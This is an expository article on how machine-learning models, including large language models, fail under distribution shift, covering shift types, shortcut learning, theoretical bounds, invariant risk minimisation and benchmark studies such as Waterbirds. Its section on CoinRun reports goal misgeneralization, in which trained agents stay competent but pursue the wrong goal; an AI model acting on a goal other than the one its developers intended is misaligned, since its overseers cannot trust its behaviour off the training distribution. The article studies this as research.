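# Robustness of large learned models to distribution shift

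## What distribution shift means for a large model

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it processes in testing or use. A trained model fits the patterns in its training data, and some of those patterns do not hold elsewhere. The problem is older than large language models but has taken a new form with them. Their training text covers so much of the web that few inputs are plainly unlike all of it, yet their answers can still change with details of an input that don't affect the right answer.

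Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, give an example from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When they asked which football team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 UEFA Champions League, the model correctly answered Liverpool. When they put random letter strings unrelated to football before the same question (about 21,000 characters in their standard set-up), it answered Napoli, with Liverpool third. The example was picked from a group of questions on which the model's accuracy moved by more than 20% over repeated trials. On some other questions in that group, the added letters turned a wrong answer into a right one.

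### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a photograph or a question, and y the right answer. The training distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and answer in training, and the test distribution Q(x, y) gives it where the model is used. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats y as a draw from P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, so the same input can have different answers. This allows for mislabelled examples and for causes that the input does not record.

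Write R_P(f) for the average error of a model f on the training distribution and R_Q(f) for its average error on the test distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, relates the two by

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where Δ(f) is the price of changing distributions. The equation only defines Δ. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between a model's error on a finite training sample and R_P(f), and it has nothing to offer on Δ until someone says how Q differs from P. A joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(x) P(y | x) and as P(y) P(x | y), and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

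In covariate shift, the input distribution changes from P(x) to Q(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it has no fur texture, and its outline may be unlike any in the training set.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how common each answer is, from P(y) to Q(y), while P(x | y) stays fixed. Suppose 80% of a clinic's influenza patients have a fever and 10% of its other patients do. In summer, when 5% of all patients have influenza, the chance that a feverish patient has it is (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30%. In winter, when 30% of patients have influenza, the chance is about 77%. The best guess about a feverish patient changes from no influenza to influenza,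 even though the fever rate in each group stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore lists P(y | x) among the things that label shift changes.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) itself, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a word that once signaled a negative opinion but becomes slang for something good. A model trained on old reviews will misread new ones that contain it. Concept shift can be arbitrarily severe. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that in a task with two possible answers, the new distribution can be Q(y | x) = 1 − P(y | x). The inputs stay the same, but the better a model did in training, the worse it now does. No method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind, because the training data contains no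 information about them.

Distribution shift also includes subpopulation shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups and only the groups' proportions change. For example, a speech recogniser may be trained in a city where one caller in twenty has a certain accent and used in one where half do.

These names are easier to apply than to justify. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) classes a general rise in wages as covariate shift. As applicants' incomes rise, a model that rates them by income slowly fails. But this is covariate shift only if someone on a given income is as likely to repay as before. If prices have risen along with wages, the same income buys less, and the chance of repayment at that income has probably changed, which would make the shift partly concept shift. Zhao says the most common mistake in the field is naming a shift without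 checking that the part that is supposed to stay fixed does.

Inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as a specified training set and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Both labels therefore depend on the training set. For example, a cartoon cat is OOD for a model trained only on photographs but ID for one trained on photographs and cartoons.

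### Core features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

Core features are properties of an input that bear the same relation to the right answer in every setting of interest. An animal's shape, for example, is a core feature for the task of naming the animal. A spurious correlation is a relation between a property and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in every such setting. One well-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) recounts that in some datasets for this task, words such as "no" and "never" strongly predict the label "contradiction". A model can score well by relying on these words, but it will then mislabel a pair of sentences that contains "never" and no contradiction.

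A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts by how they perform, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. They add that animals and people learn shortcuts too.

Zhao gives a simple example of distribution shift. The answer y is either +1 or −1, and the input has two parts, x_core and x_spur. In every environment, y is the sign of x_core, while x_spur agrees with y with a probability p that differs between environments. If p is 0.95 in training, a model that uses only x_spur is right 95% of the time. In an environment where p is 0.1, that model is right 10% of the time, while a model that uses x_core is always right. If every training environment has the same p, the training data contain no evidence that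 x_spur is unreliable.

The core rule scores 100% in training here, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the shortcut. Zhao's explanation is that the shortcut may be easier for a network to learn. The change in p in this example can also be classed as either of two kinds of shift. It is a covariate shift when the whole input is considered, because the right answer for each input stays the same. For a model that uses only x_spur, it amounts to a concept shift, because the answer that goes with a given value of x_spur has changed. The harm a shift does therefore depends on what the model has learned as well as on the data.

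### Natural, corrupted and adversarial inputs

Shifts also differ in where they come from. A natural shift arises in the world, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a language acquires new slang. A synthetic corruption is a known distortion that someone applies to existing inputs, such as blur on an image or typing errors in a sentence. Corruptions are convenient because the experimenter can set their strength and knows that the right answer has not changed. However, a model that copes with artificial typing errors may still do badly on the errors that people make.

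An adversarial input is one that somebody has built to make a particular model fail. An attacker who has the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can calculate which small change does the most damage; an attacker without them can try one input after another. Under natural shift or corruption, the relevant measure is average error over Q, a distribution that does not depend on the model. Under attack, it is the error after the worst change the attacker can make, and a model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The two problems share a cause, since an attacker who finds a shortcut can exploit it, as Kumar and Mishra point out.

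### Where a large model meets its data

The classic account of distribution shift assumes one training set and one test set, but a large language model is trained on several datasets in turn. Zhang and colleagues list the stages for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release intermediate versions. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Midtraining uses smaller, selected mixtures with a lot of mathematics, computer code or questions with answers, and a further stage adapts the model to longer documents. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, then takes three steps for Olmo 3. The model learns to imitate sample answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and finally trains on problems whose solutions a program can check.

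After that the parameters stay fixed, and new data reach the model only through the prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. A model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Zhao likens the examples to a tiny dataset from the target distribution, which helps if they are representative but can otherwise point the model to the wrong cue.

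An input can be in-distribution for one training stage and out-of-distribution for another. For example, a question in Swahili may be similar to some of the pretraining text but quite unlike a fine-tuning set written in English.

It is often impossible to tell whether an input is outside the pretraining distribution. Developers usually don't disclose the training mixture, and when it includes a large part of the web, even they may have trouble saying what is missing from it. As Zhao notes, a model can then look robust merely because a benchmark resembles something in its pretraining data. The same problem affects image models, because test images with no counterpart on the web are hard to find. Even the random letters in front of the football question are only presumed to be OOD, since the web also contains garbled text.

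Researchers have ways around this, but each has limits. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors, so any word with a typing error is OOD. This is about as clear as a case of OOD gets, but it applies only to a toy model. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tests commercial models on sixty graduate economics problems that he keeps private. Keeping them private makes it unlikely that a model has trained on those exact problems, but the models have very probably trained on many similar ones.

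### Three sensitivities

Much of the work on language models tests whether a model's answer changes when researchers alter something that should not affect it. This avoids having to decide whether an input is out of distribution. The alterations fall into three groups, depending on whether they involve regularities in the training data, the wording of the prompt, or the surrounding context.

A model can rely on a regularity in its training data instead of the meaning of a question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to associate a grammatical pattern with a subject area. In their main example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Where is Paris undefined?", a nonsensical question with the same grammatical pattern. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the word "Paris" alone might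 be enough to prompt "France". The models that the researchers fine-tuned provide stronger evidence, since their accuracy dropped sharply when a question about one subject used the grammatical pattern of another.

A model is sensitive to wording if its answers change when someone rephrases a prompt, changes its layout or reorders the options of a multiple-choice question without altering what it asks. Kumar and Mishra attribute this sensitivity to overfitting on the instruction formats used in training. That is a reasonable guess, but a test that only rewords prompts cannot confirm it.

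The surrounding context is everything in the prompt besides the question, including earlier turns of a conversation, retrieved web pages, and logs that a programming assistant has to read. The Liverpool and Napoli example falls into this category, as does Akimitsu's experiment, in which the added passage reads like part of the economics problem but is irrelevant to its solution. Such a passage can mislead a model by its content, which random letters lack, so the two results may well need different explanations.

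### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct way to show that a regularity in the training data causes a failure is to train models that differ only in that regularity and compare their behaviour. Shaib and colleagues controlled their fine-tuning set, in which each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, but they did not control the pretraining data. The models they fine-tuned had already been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Controlling all of the training data is seldom affordable except with small models, and it is unclear whether larger models would behave the same way.

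Tests of finished models also allow causal claims, but about the prompt rather than the training. Akimitsu gave 38 models the same problems with and without the irrelevant passage, so the passage caused the accuracy loss he measured, about 12 percentage points. His experiment does not show what about their training made the models susceptible. Comparing finished models does not settle that either, because models from different developers differ in size, data and training method all at once. Zhang and colleagues describe even their comparison within the Olmo 3 family as observational, although the versions they compared started from the same pretrained model and went through different midtraining mixtures.

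People want to know how often a system fails in practice, and records of real use come closest to showing this. These records are also the hardest to interpret, because the users, their questions and often the model itself change over the same months.

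## Mathematical results on learning under shift

A mathematical result about distribution shift holds for every model and dataset that meet its assumptions. Most such results concern linear rules or very small networks. They can explain how a failure could arise in a large model, but other evidence has to show whether it actually arises that way.

### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known limit on Δ(f), the price of changing distributions, for tasks with two possible answers. They call the training distribution P the source and the distribution of use Q the target, and they consider a fixed class of rules, such as all linear rules. For every rule f in the class,

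R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

R_P(f) is the source error, which can be estimated from labelled training data. The divergence d(P, Q) measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on how often rules in the class disagree on each. Any two rules disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and ½ d(P, Q) is the largest gap between those shares over all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires inputs from both domains but no labels, because we can check whether two rules disagree without knowing which is right.

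The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. The rule that achieves it, f*, is called the best joint predictor. The proof compares f with f*. On the target, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ d(P, Q). On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound. With finite samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

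Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained models to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of one type of product, such as books, and then used them to classify reviews of clothing. To approximate the divergence, they trained a linear model to tell the two types of review apart. Target error was higher for more distant product types, as the theory predicts. But the bound was useless as a numerical guarantee, because for books and DVDs the estimated divergence alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing.

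They treated λ as negligible, reasoning that a single list of positive and negative words should work for every product. They could not check this from unlabelled reviews, because measuring λ requires labelled target data to find the target error of f*. Anyone with enough labelled target data could train on it directly.

### A shortcut that is optimal in training

Suppose the right answer y is +1 or −1, equally often, and a model receives two noisy features. Feature 1 has mean y and standard deviation 1. Feature 2 has mean y and standard deviation 0.5, and its noise is independent of feature 1's. The best linear rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 4. The resulting score has mean 5y and variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so the rule is right 98.7% of the time.

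Now let feature 2 change while feature 1 stays as it was:

| Feature 2 in use | Accuracy of the rule with weights 1 and 4 | Accuracy of feature 1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Uninformative (mean 0) | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Sign flipped (mean −y) | 9.0% | 84.1% |

The rule that relies on feature 2 was optimal on the training distribution, so more training data of the same kind or a better training algorithm would only bring a model closer to that rule.

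The bound holds here but is of little use. When feature 2 flips, the source error is 1.3% and ½ d(P, Q) is at least 65.2%. The best joint predictor uses only feature 1 and is wrong 15.9% of the time in each domain, so λ is 31.7%. The bound on target error is therefore at least 98.2%, while the true target error is 91.0%.

The same example shows why unlabelled data cannot reveal λ. Suppose that feature 1 flips instead and feature 2 keeps its meaning. The unlabelled target inputs have exactly the same distribution as before, with one feature centred on +1 and the other on −1, but λ is now only 4.6%, and the trained rule scores 91.0% instead of 9.0%.

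Domain-adversarial training learns a representation of the inputs in which source and target look alike. This lowers the divergence, but Zhao warns that it can also raise λ. In the example, each feature taken alone has the same distribution before and after the flip, so discarding either one removes the divergence entirely. Feature 2 has the lower source error (2.3% against 15.9%), so a method guided by source error and divergence would keep it. If feature 2 is the one that flipped, the method would be wrong on 97.7% of target inputs.

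The target may also contain inputs that never occur in the source. Zhao gives a short proof that no learner can guarantee success on these inputs from source data alone. Two target problems can agree on every source input but have opposite answers on the new inputs. The source data are identical for both problems, so the learner produces the same rule, which gives the right answer for each new input in only one of them.

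### Shortcuts when the core feature is perfect

In the two-feature example, the shortcut adds information because feature 1 is noisy. Models can also learn a shortcut when the core feature alone determines the answer, and one set of explanations for this is based on margins.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The margin of an example is the model's score multiplied by the right answer, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the model is right. If some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, long training on cross-entropy brings a linear model towards the max-margin rule. Up to scale, this is the rule with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

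Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, the core features determine the answer y and have the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, and among examples with the same answer it is independent of the core features. The input lists the core and spurious features side by side. In the smallest such task, with one core feature equal to y, the max-margin rule ignores the spurious feature however strongly it correlates with the answer.

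When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin rules to images of handwritten digits, fitting more examples required larger weights. They suspected this was because larger samples include more hard cases, but they took the pattern as given and worked out its consequences.

Suppose that most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand. A rule that goes by shape alone has to fit every animal, which takes weights of size ‖w_all‖. Another rule can put some weight on the background, which takes care of the majority, and use shape to fit the few exceptions, such as cows on sand. Fitting the exceptions alone takes weights of size ‖w_min‖. If ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, the mixed rule needs smaller weights overall, so it beats the shape rule under the max-margin criterion. With the background coded as +1 or −1, its weight w_spur satisfies

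1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_spur ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1.

If ‖w_min‖ is 1/25 of ‖w_all‖, then w_spur is at least 0.6. Swapping the backgrounds then lowers the margin of each majority example by at least 1.2, so those with a margin of 1 are misclassified. As the correlation in the training data weakens, ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ approaches 1 and the upper limit on w_spur falls towards 0.

Gradient descent can also pick up the spurious feature even when the max-margin rule would ignore it. Early in training, every example affects the weights about equally. If the spurious feature agrees with the answer in a share p of examples, its weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1. As the model fits the data, the gradients shrink, so later updates correct the weights less. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the spurious feature's influence, relative to the core features', then falls only as 1/ln t, where t is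 training time. At that rate, the influence at t = 1,000 does not halve until t = 1,000,000.

To test this effect in neural networks, they took a balanced dataset and copied the examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the answer until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying examples does not change the max-margin rule, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the spurious feature, for both digits and small photographs.

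*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. One coordinate of the input equals the right answer, +1 or −1. Another is a shortcut, either +10 or −10, whose sign matches the answer in 90% of training examples. The other 298 coordinates are random noise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the answer only 10% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%, and even 50,000 passes through the training data did not raise it above chance.

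The shortcut's values are ten times as large as the core feature's, so it can contribute as much to the score with a tenth of the weight. A model that relies on the shortcut misclassifies the exceptions, about 100 training examples where the shortcut is wrong, but it can memorise them by their noise. The weights used to memorise the exceptions raise their margins in proportion to the number of input coordinates, d, and disturb the other examples only in proportion to √d. Memorised noise doesn't help the model classify new exceptions. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong.

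Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin rule very probably depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if four conditions hold. The training set must be large enough, fewer than a tenth of its examples can be exceptions, the data must have enough coordinates relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut's values must be large enough. The model need not have more weights than training examples, a condition that earlier work had often blamed. The researchers instead blame the preference for large margins. If a linear model with fewer weights than examples gives every training example exactly the same margin, it must use the core feature alone.

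### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules even when more complex ones are available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the simplicity of a feature by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the two classes occupy alternating bands needs several.

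Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and an input made up of a one-cut feature, a three-band feature and random noise. Either feature alone predicts the answer perfectly. With a particular random initialisation and step size, and a training set neither too small nor too large relative to the number of input coordinates, the network soon classifies almost perfectly. It uses the one-cut feature, and its weights on the three-band feature hardly change during training.

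In experiments, the preference for simple features was just as strong in larger networks. Shah and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and randomly swapping the photographs did not change their accuracy. One of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on only the photographs, so they were not too hard to learn. In another test, on artificial data, small networks relied on a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy over complex features that could each give 100%. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

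This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a preference for large margins causes shortcuts. In these datasets, a rule that combined all the features would have a much larger margin than the one the networks learned, so a stronger preference for large margins should have pushed them towards the complex features. Puli and colleagues' linear model relies on a shortcut because it maximises the margin, whereas Shah and colleagues' networks do so while failing to maximise it. Shortcuts can evidently arise through different mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

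Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones. Testing this requires a definition of a feature that applies outside artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on composite images like these because it had no such definition. They give a rigorous definition of simplicity bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, study how the bias develops in networks of the same depth that start from small weights. Early in training, the hidden units line up along a few directions, however many units there are. For one family of datasets, the bias grows stronger later in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may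 transfer better to OOD data, and their experiments on images support this.

### From small models to large networks

Large language models do not satisfy several of these assumptions. The margin results assume a feature that predicts the answer perfectly, so that training can drive the loss to zero. No such feature exists in pretraining, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. The results may apply better to fine-tuning, where a large model can classify a small dataset perfectly.

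Scale and simplicity also mean something different after pretraining. In Puli and colleagues' example, the model relies on the shortcut partly because the shortcut's values are ten times as large, a factor the experimenters chose. In a pretrained network, scale corresponds to how strongly the network already represents each feature, which depends on its earlier training. If pretraining has made the core feature prominent and the shortcut faint, the theorem's condition on scale fails and it no longer predicts a shortcut. This is a plausible reason why pretraining might help, but none of these theorems establishes that it does. Nagarajan and colleagues expect many other kinds of failure in deep networks on realistic tasks.

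### Underspecification

In the theorems about shortcuts, almost every training run leads to the same mistake. But sometimes the training data don't determine whether a model relies on a core feature or a shortcut, and the result can depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ID test data but behave differently under shift.

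A calculation with two runs shows how this can happen. Suppose both features equal y exactly in training, and a linear model starts from small weights set by the random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices in a run. Run A starts at (0.02, −0.01) and run B at (−0.01, 0.02). Because the features are identical in training, each step changes both weights by the same amount. The sum of the weights grows from 0.01, but their difference stays at 0.03 in run A and −0.03 in run B.

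Once the sum has reached 6, the weights are (3.015, 2.985) in run A and (2.985, 3.015) in run B. Both runs have 100% training accuracy and the same cross-entropy loss, about 0.0025. If feature 2 then changes sign, the score becomes y times the difference between the first and second weights, so run A is right on every input and run B is wrong on every input. Across many seeds, about half the runs would do as well as A and the other half as badly as B.

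Real features are never exact duplicates, so real runs should differ less. D'Amour and colleagues still found runs with similar ID accuracy that performed differently on shifted data, in image classification, medical imaging and language processing, among other fields. ID accuracy gives no reason to choose among such runs. Retraining with new seeds and comparing the runs on shifted data can expose these differences, but not a shortcut that every run learns.

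### Learning from several environments

If the training data come from several environments, such as several hospitals, a correlation that differs between them is suspect. Arjovsky and colleagues based invariant risk minimisation on this idea in 2019. As Zhao describes it, the method looks for a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w acting on Φ that together minimise the total error over the training environments, subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in each environment separately.

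In the earlier example with two noisy features, feature 2 might have mean y in one training environment and mean 0 in another. With both features in the representation, the best weights would be (1, 4) in the first environment and (1, 0) in the second. No single classifier is best in both, so the method must reject this representation. Feature 1 alone has the same best weight in both environments, so it meets the condition. The condition is hard to enforce in practice, and the usual substitute is a penalty on how much w could still improve in each environment. Zhao calls this a heuristic that can be sensitive to how the model scales its features.

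*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear model, invariant risk minimization reliably finds the core features only if there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features can look invariant.

For example, suppose the data contain feature 1 and two spurious features that each have standard deviation 1 and independent noise. The spurious features have means 2y and 0 in one training environment, and 0 and 2y in the other. Each spurious feature alone is unreliable, but their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments. Adding this sum to feature 1 gives a rule with 95.8% accuracy in both, so the method selects it over feature 1 alone, which has 84.1% accuracy. In a new environment where both spurious features have mean −y, the selected rule's accuracy is 28.2%. A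 third training environment of that kind would have shown that the sum is unreliable.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model can nearly satisfy the method's objective and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on inputs unlike the training data. These results do not refute the basic idea, but they suggest that it requires data divided into many environments. Web text is not divided this way, and it probably contains far more spurious features than anyone could collect environments for. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite a large benchmark comparison in which ordinary training did about as well as methods designed for shift.

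### What text leaves out

A standard correction for covariate shift is to give each training example x the weight Q(x)/P(x), so that examples typical of the target count for more. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) explain why this can fail for text in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. Omitted variable bias is the error from leaving out a variable that affects both the answers and the difference between the distributions.

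Suppose that "this is sick" is meant as praise 90% of the time when teenagers write it and 10% of the time when older people do. If teenagers wrote 80% of the training examples of this sentence, it is praise in 74% of them. If they write only 20% of the examples on the site where the model is used, it is praise in 26% of those. When the sentence is equally common in both places, its weight based on the text is 1, so reweighting does not change the 74% estimate. The shift is a pure covariate shift if the model's input includes both the text and the writer's age, but it is a concept shift if the input is the text alone, and then no weights computed from the text can correct it.

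Lin and colleagues add that a model can also lose information that the text does contain. Software computes the weights from a numerical representation of the text, and whatever the representation drops is omitted too. The researchers assume that covariate shift would hold if one knew the full text and all the relevant outside variables, and that every combination of these in the target could also occur in the source. They then bound the gap between the target loss estimated from the representation and the true target loss by

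ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The data determine σ, which measures how poorly the representation predicts the model's loss, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven. A user has to assume values for the other three quantities, because the data available for reweighting do not determine them. C_Y is how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D is how much they would change the weights, and ρ is how strongly those two effects are correlated.

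Lin and colleagues applied this to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, using MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, as the source. The targets were two altered versions of MATH, one with changes to surface details such as the numbers and one with changes to the reasoning a problem requires. A standard correction, which combines reweighting with a prediction of the loss, overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both versions, and by more where the reasoning had changed. Representations from smaller language models barely distinguished the problems with changed reasoning from the originals, so weights based on them could correct very little.

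The researchers inferred the strength of the omitted variables by raising its assumed value until the bound reached the true result. This method requires labelled target data, and it attributes the whole discrepancy to omitted variables, although errors in estimating the weights would also produce one. In separate experiments, they trained simple linear models to do well in the worst case the bound allows. As they raised the assumed strength, performance on the target improved and then declined. The best value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech, so a value that suits one task can be far too pessimistic for another.

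Applying this to a large model's actual training data is even harder. The researchers used MATH as a stand-in for the source because they expected GPT-4.1 to have seen it in training, but MATH can be only a small part of the model's training data. Outsiders don't have access to the full training mixture, so they cannot compute Q(x)/P(x), even for differences that appear in the text.

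## Experiments on models trained from known data

An experimenter can test whether a particular correlation produces a shortcut by building it into a training set, training a model, and then testing the model on inputs where the correlation no longer holds. If nothing else about the inputs has changed, the broken correlation must have caused any drop in accuracy. Training more models on data with a weaker correlation then shows how strong it has to be to cause a drop. This method cannot show how common such correlations are in the data that developers actually use.

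### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces Waterbirds, an image dataset made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

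The researchers fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst (worst-group accuracy) was 60.0%. An average can hide such a failure because the groups differ so much in size. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training data, so in a test set with the same proportions, a model could misclassify all of them and lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy.

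The network had classified all 56 exceptions correctly in training, but this accuracy did not carry over to new images. That is consistent with memorisation, as in Puli and colleagues' linear model. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network fitted all the exceptions, average accuracy was still 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. A training method that targets the worst group reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy with the same images, so a shortage of examples does not fully explain the low scores.

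Gaps also appeared in datasets where nobody had planted a correlation. On MultiNLI, one of the natural language inference datasets where negation words predict contradiction, the early language model BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. The cause is less certain than with Waterbirds, because sentence pairs that break the pattern may also be harder for other reasons.

### Agents that miss the coin

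Planted correlations can also affect which goal a system pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, to train agents on CoinRun. This is a video game where the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin.

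The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent under shift but acts as if it had a different goal from the one training rewarded. An agent whose skills had failed to generalize would instead die or get stuck.

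An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, so the success rate alone can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so they did not ignore it completely.

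The strongest evidence that the coin's fixed position caused the failure comes from training agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often, and larger shares helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere. Varying the position worked less well in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region around that corner, agents kept relying on its usual location unless the region was quite large.

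Waterbirds contains exceptions too, but they helped much less than the random coins. This may be because a network can memorise 56 images, whereas CoinRun's levels are generated by a program and are too varied to memorise.

Which goal an agent has learned is also a matter of interpretation. An agent that heads for the wall at the end of a level behaves just like one that goes right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the second explanation. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was an error only if the designer meant shape. The failures in these games were consistent across random seeds, unlike those in the calculation on underspecification.

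### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Shaib and colleagues built their fine-tuning set from pairs of entities in T-REx, a collection of facts derived from Wikipedia. The pairs, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, covered 17 types of fact about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech.

The researchers kept the wording neutral so that it would not reveal the subject. In the sentence for countries, one entity "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another, and in the sentence for genres, one "evidently shares an established relationship with" the other. They used the resulting 21,606 examples to fine-tune OLMo 2 models (predecessors of Olmo 3) with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

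The researchers then asked for the second entity of each pair, using either the pattern paired with that type of fact in training or a pattern from another subject. They also kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites. The table gives the accuracy of the versions that had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Model size | Original words, matching pattern | Original words, mismatched pattern | Opposite words, matching pattern | Opposite words, mismatched pattern |
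|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 41% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 49% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 56% |

With the original words, mismatched patterns lowered the models' accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points, and the largest model lost the most. Reversing the meaning of the words made almost no difference as long as the pattern matched. But the pattern was not enough by itself. When the researchers filled it with random words of the right parts of speech, accuracy was at most 24%.

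These results show that the models learned the planted correlation, but it is less clear that using it was an error. Because the wording is neutral, only the pattern in the sentence indicates which fact to supply. The training set has about two examples per subject entity, so some entities probably appear with more than one type of fact. A model that names a genre when given the genre pattern is then following its training data, even though the test counts only the country as correct.

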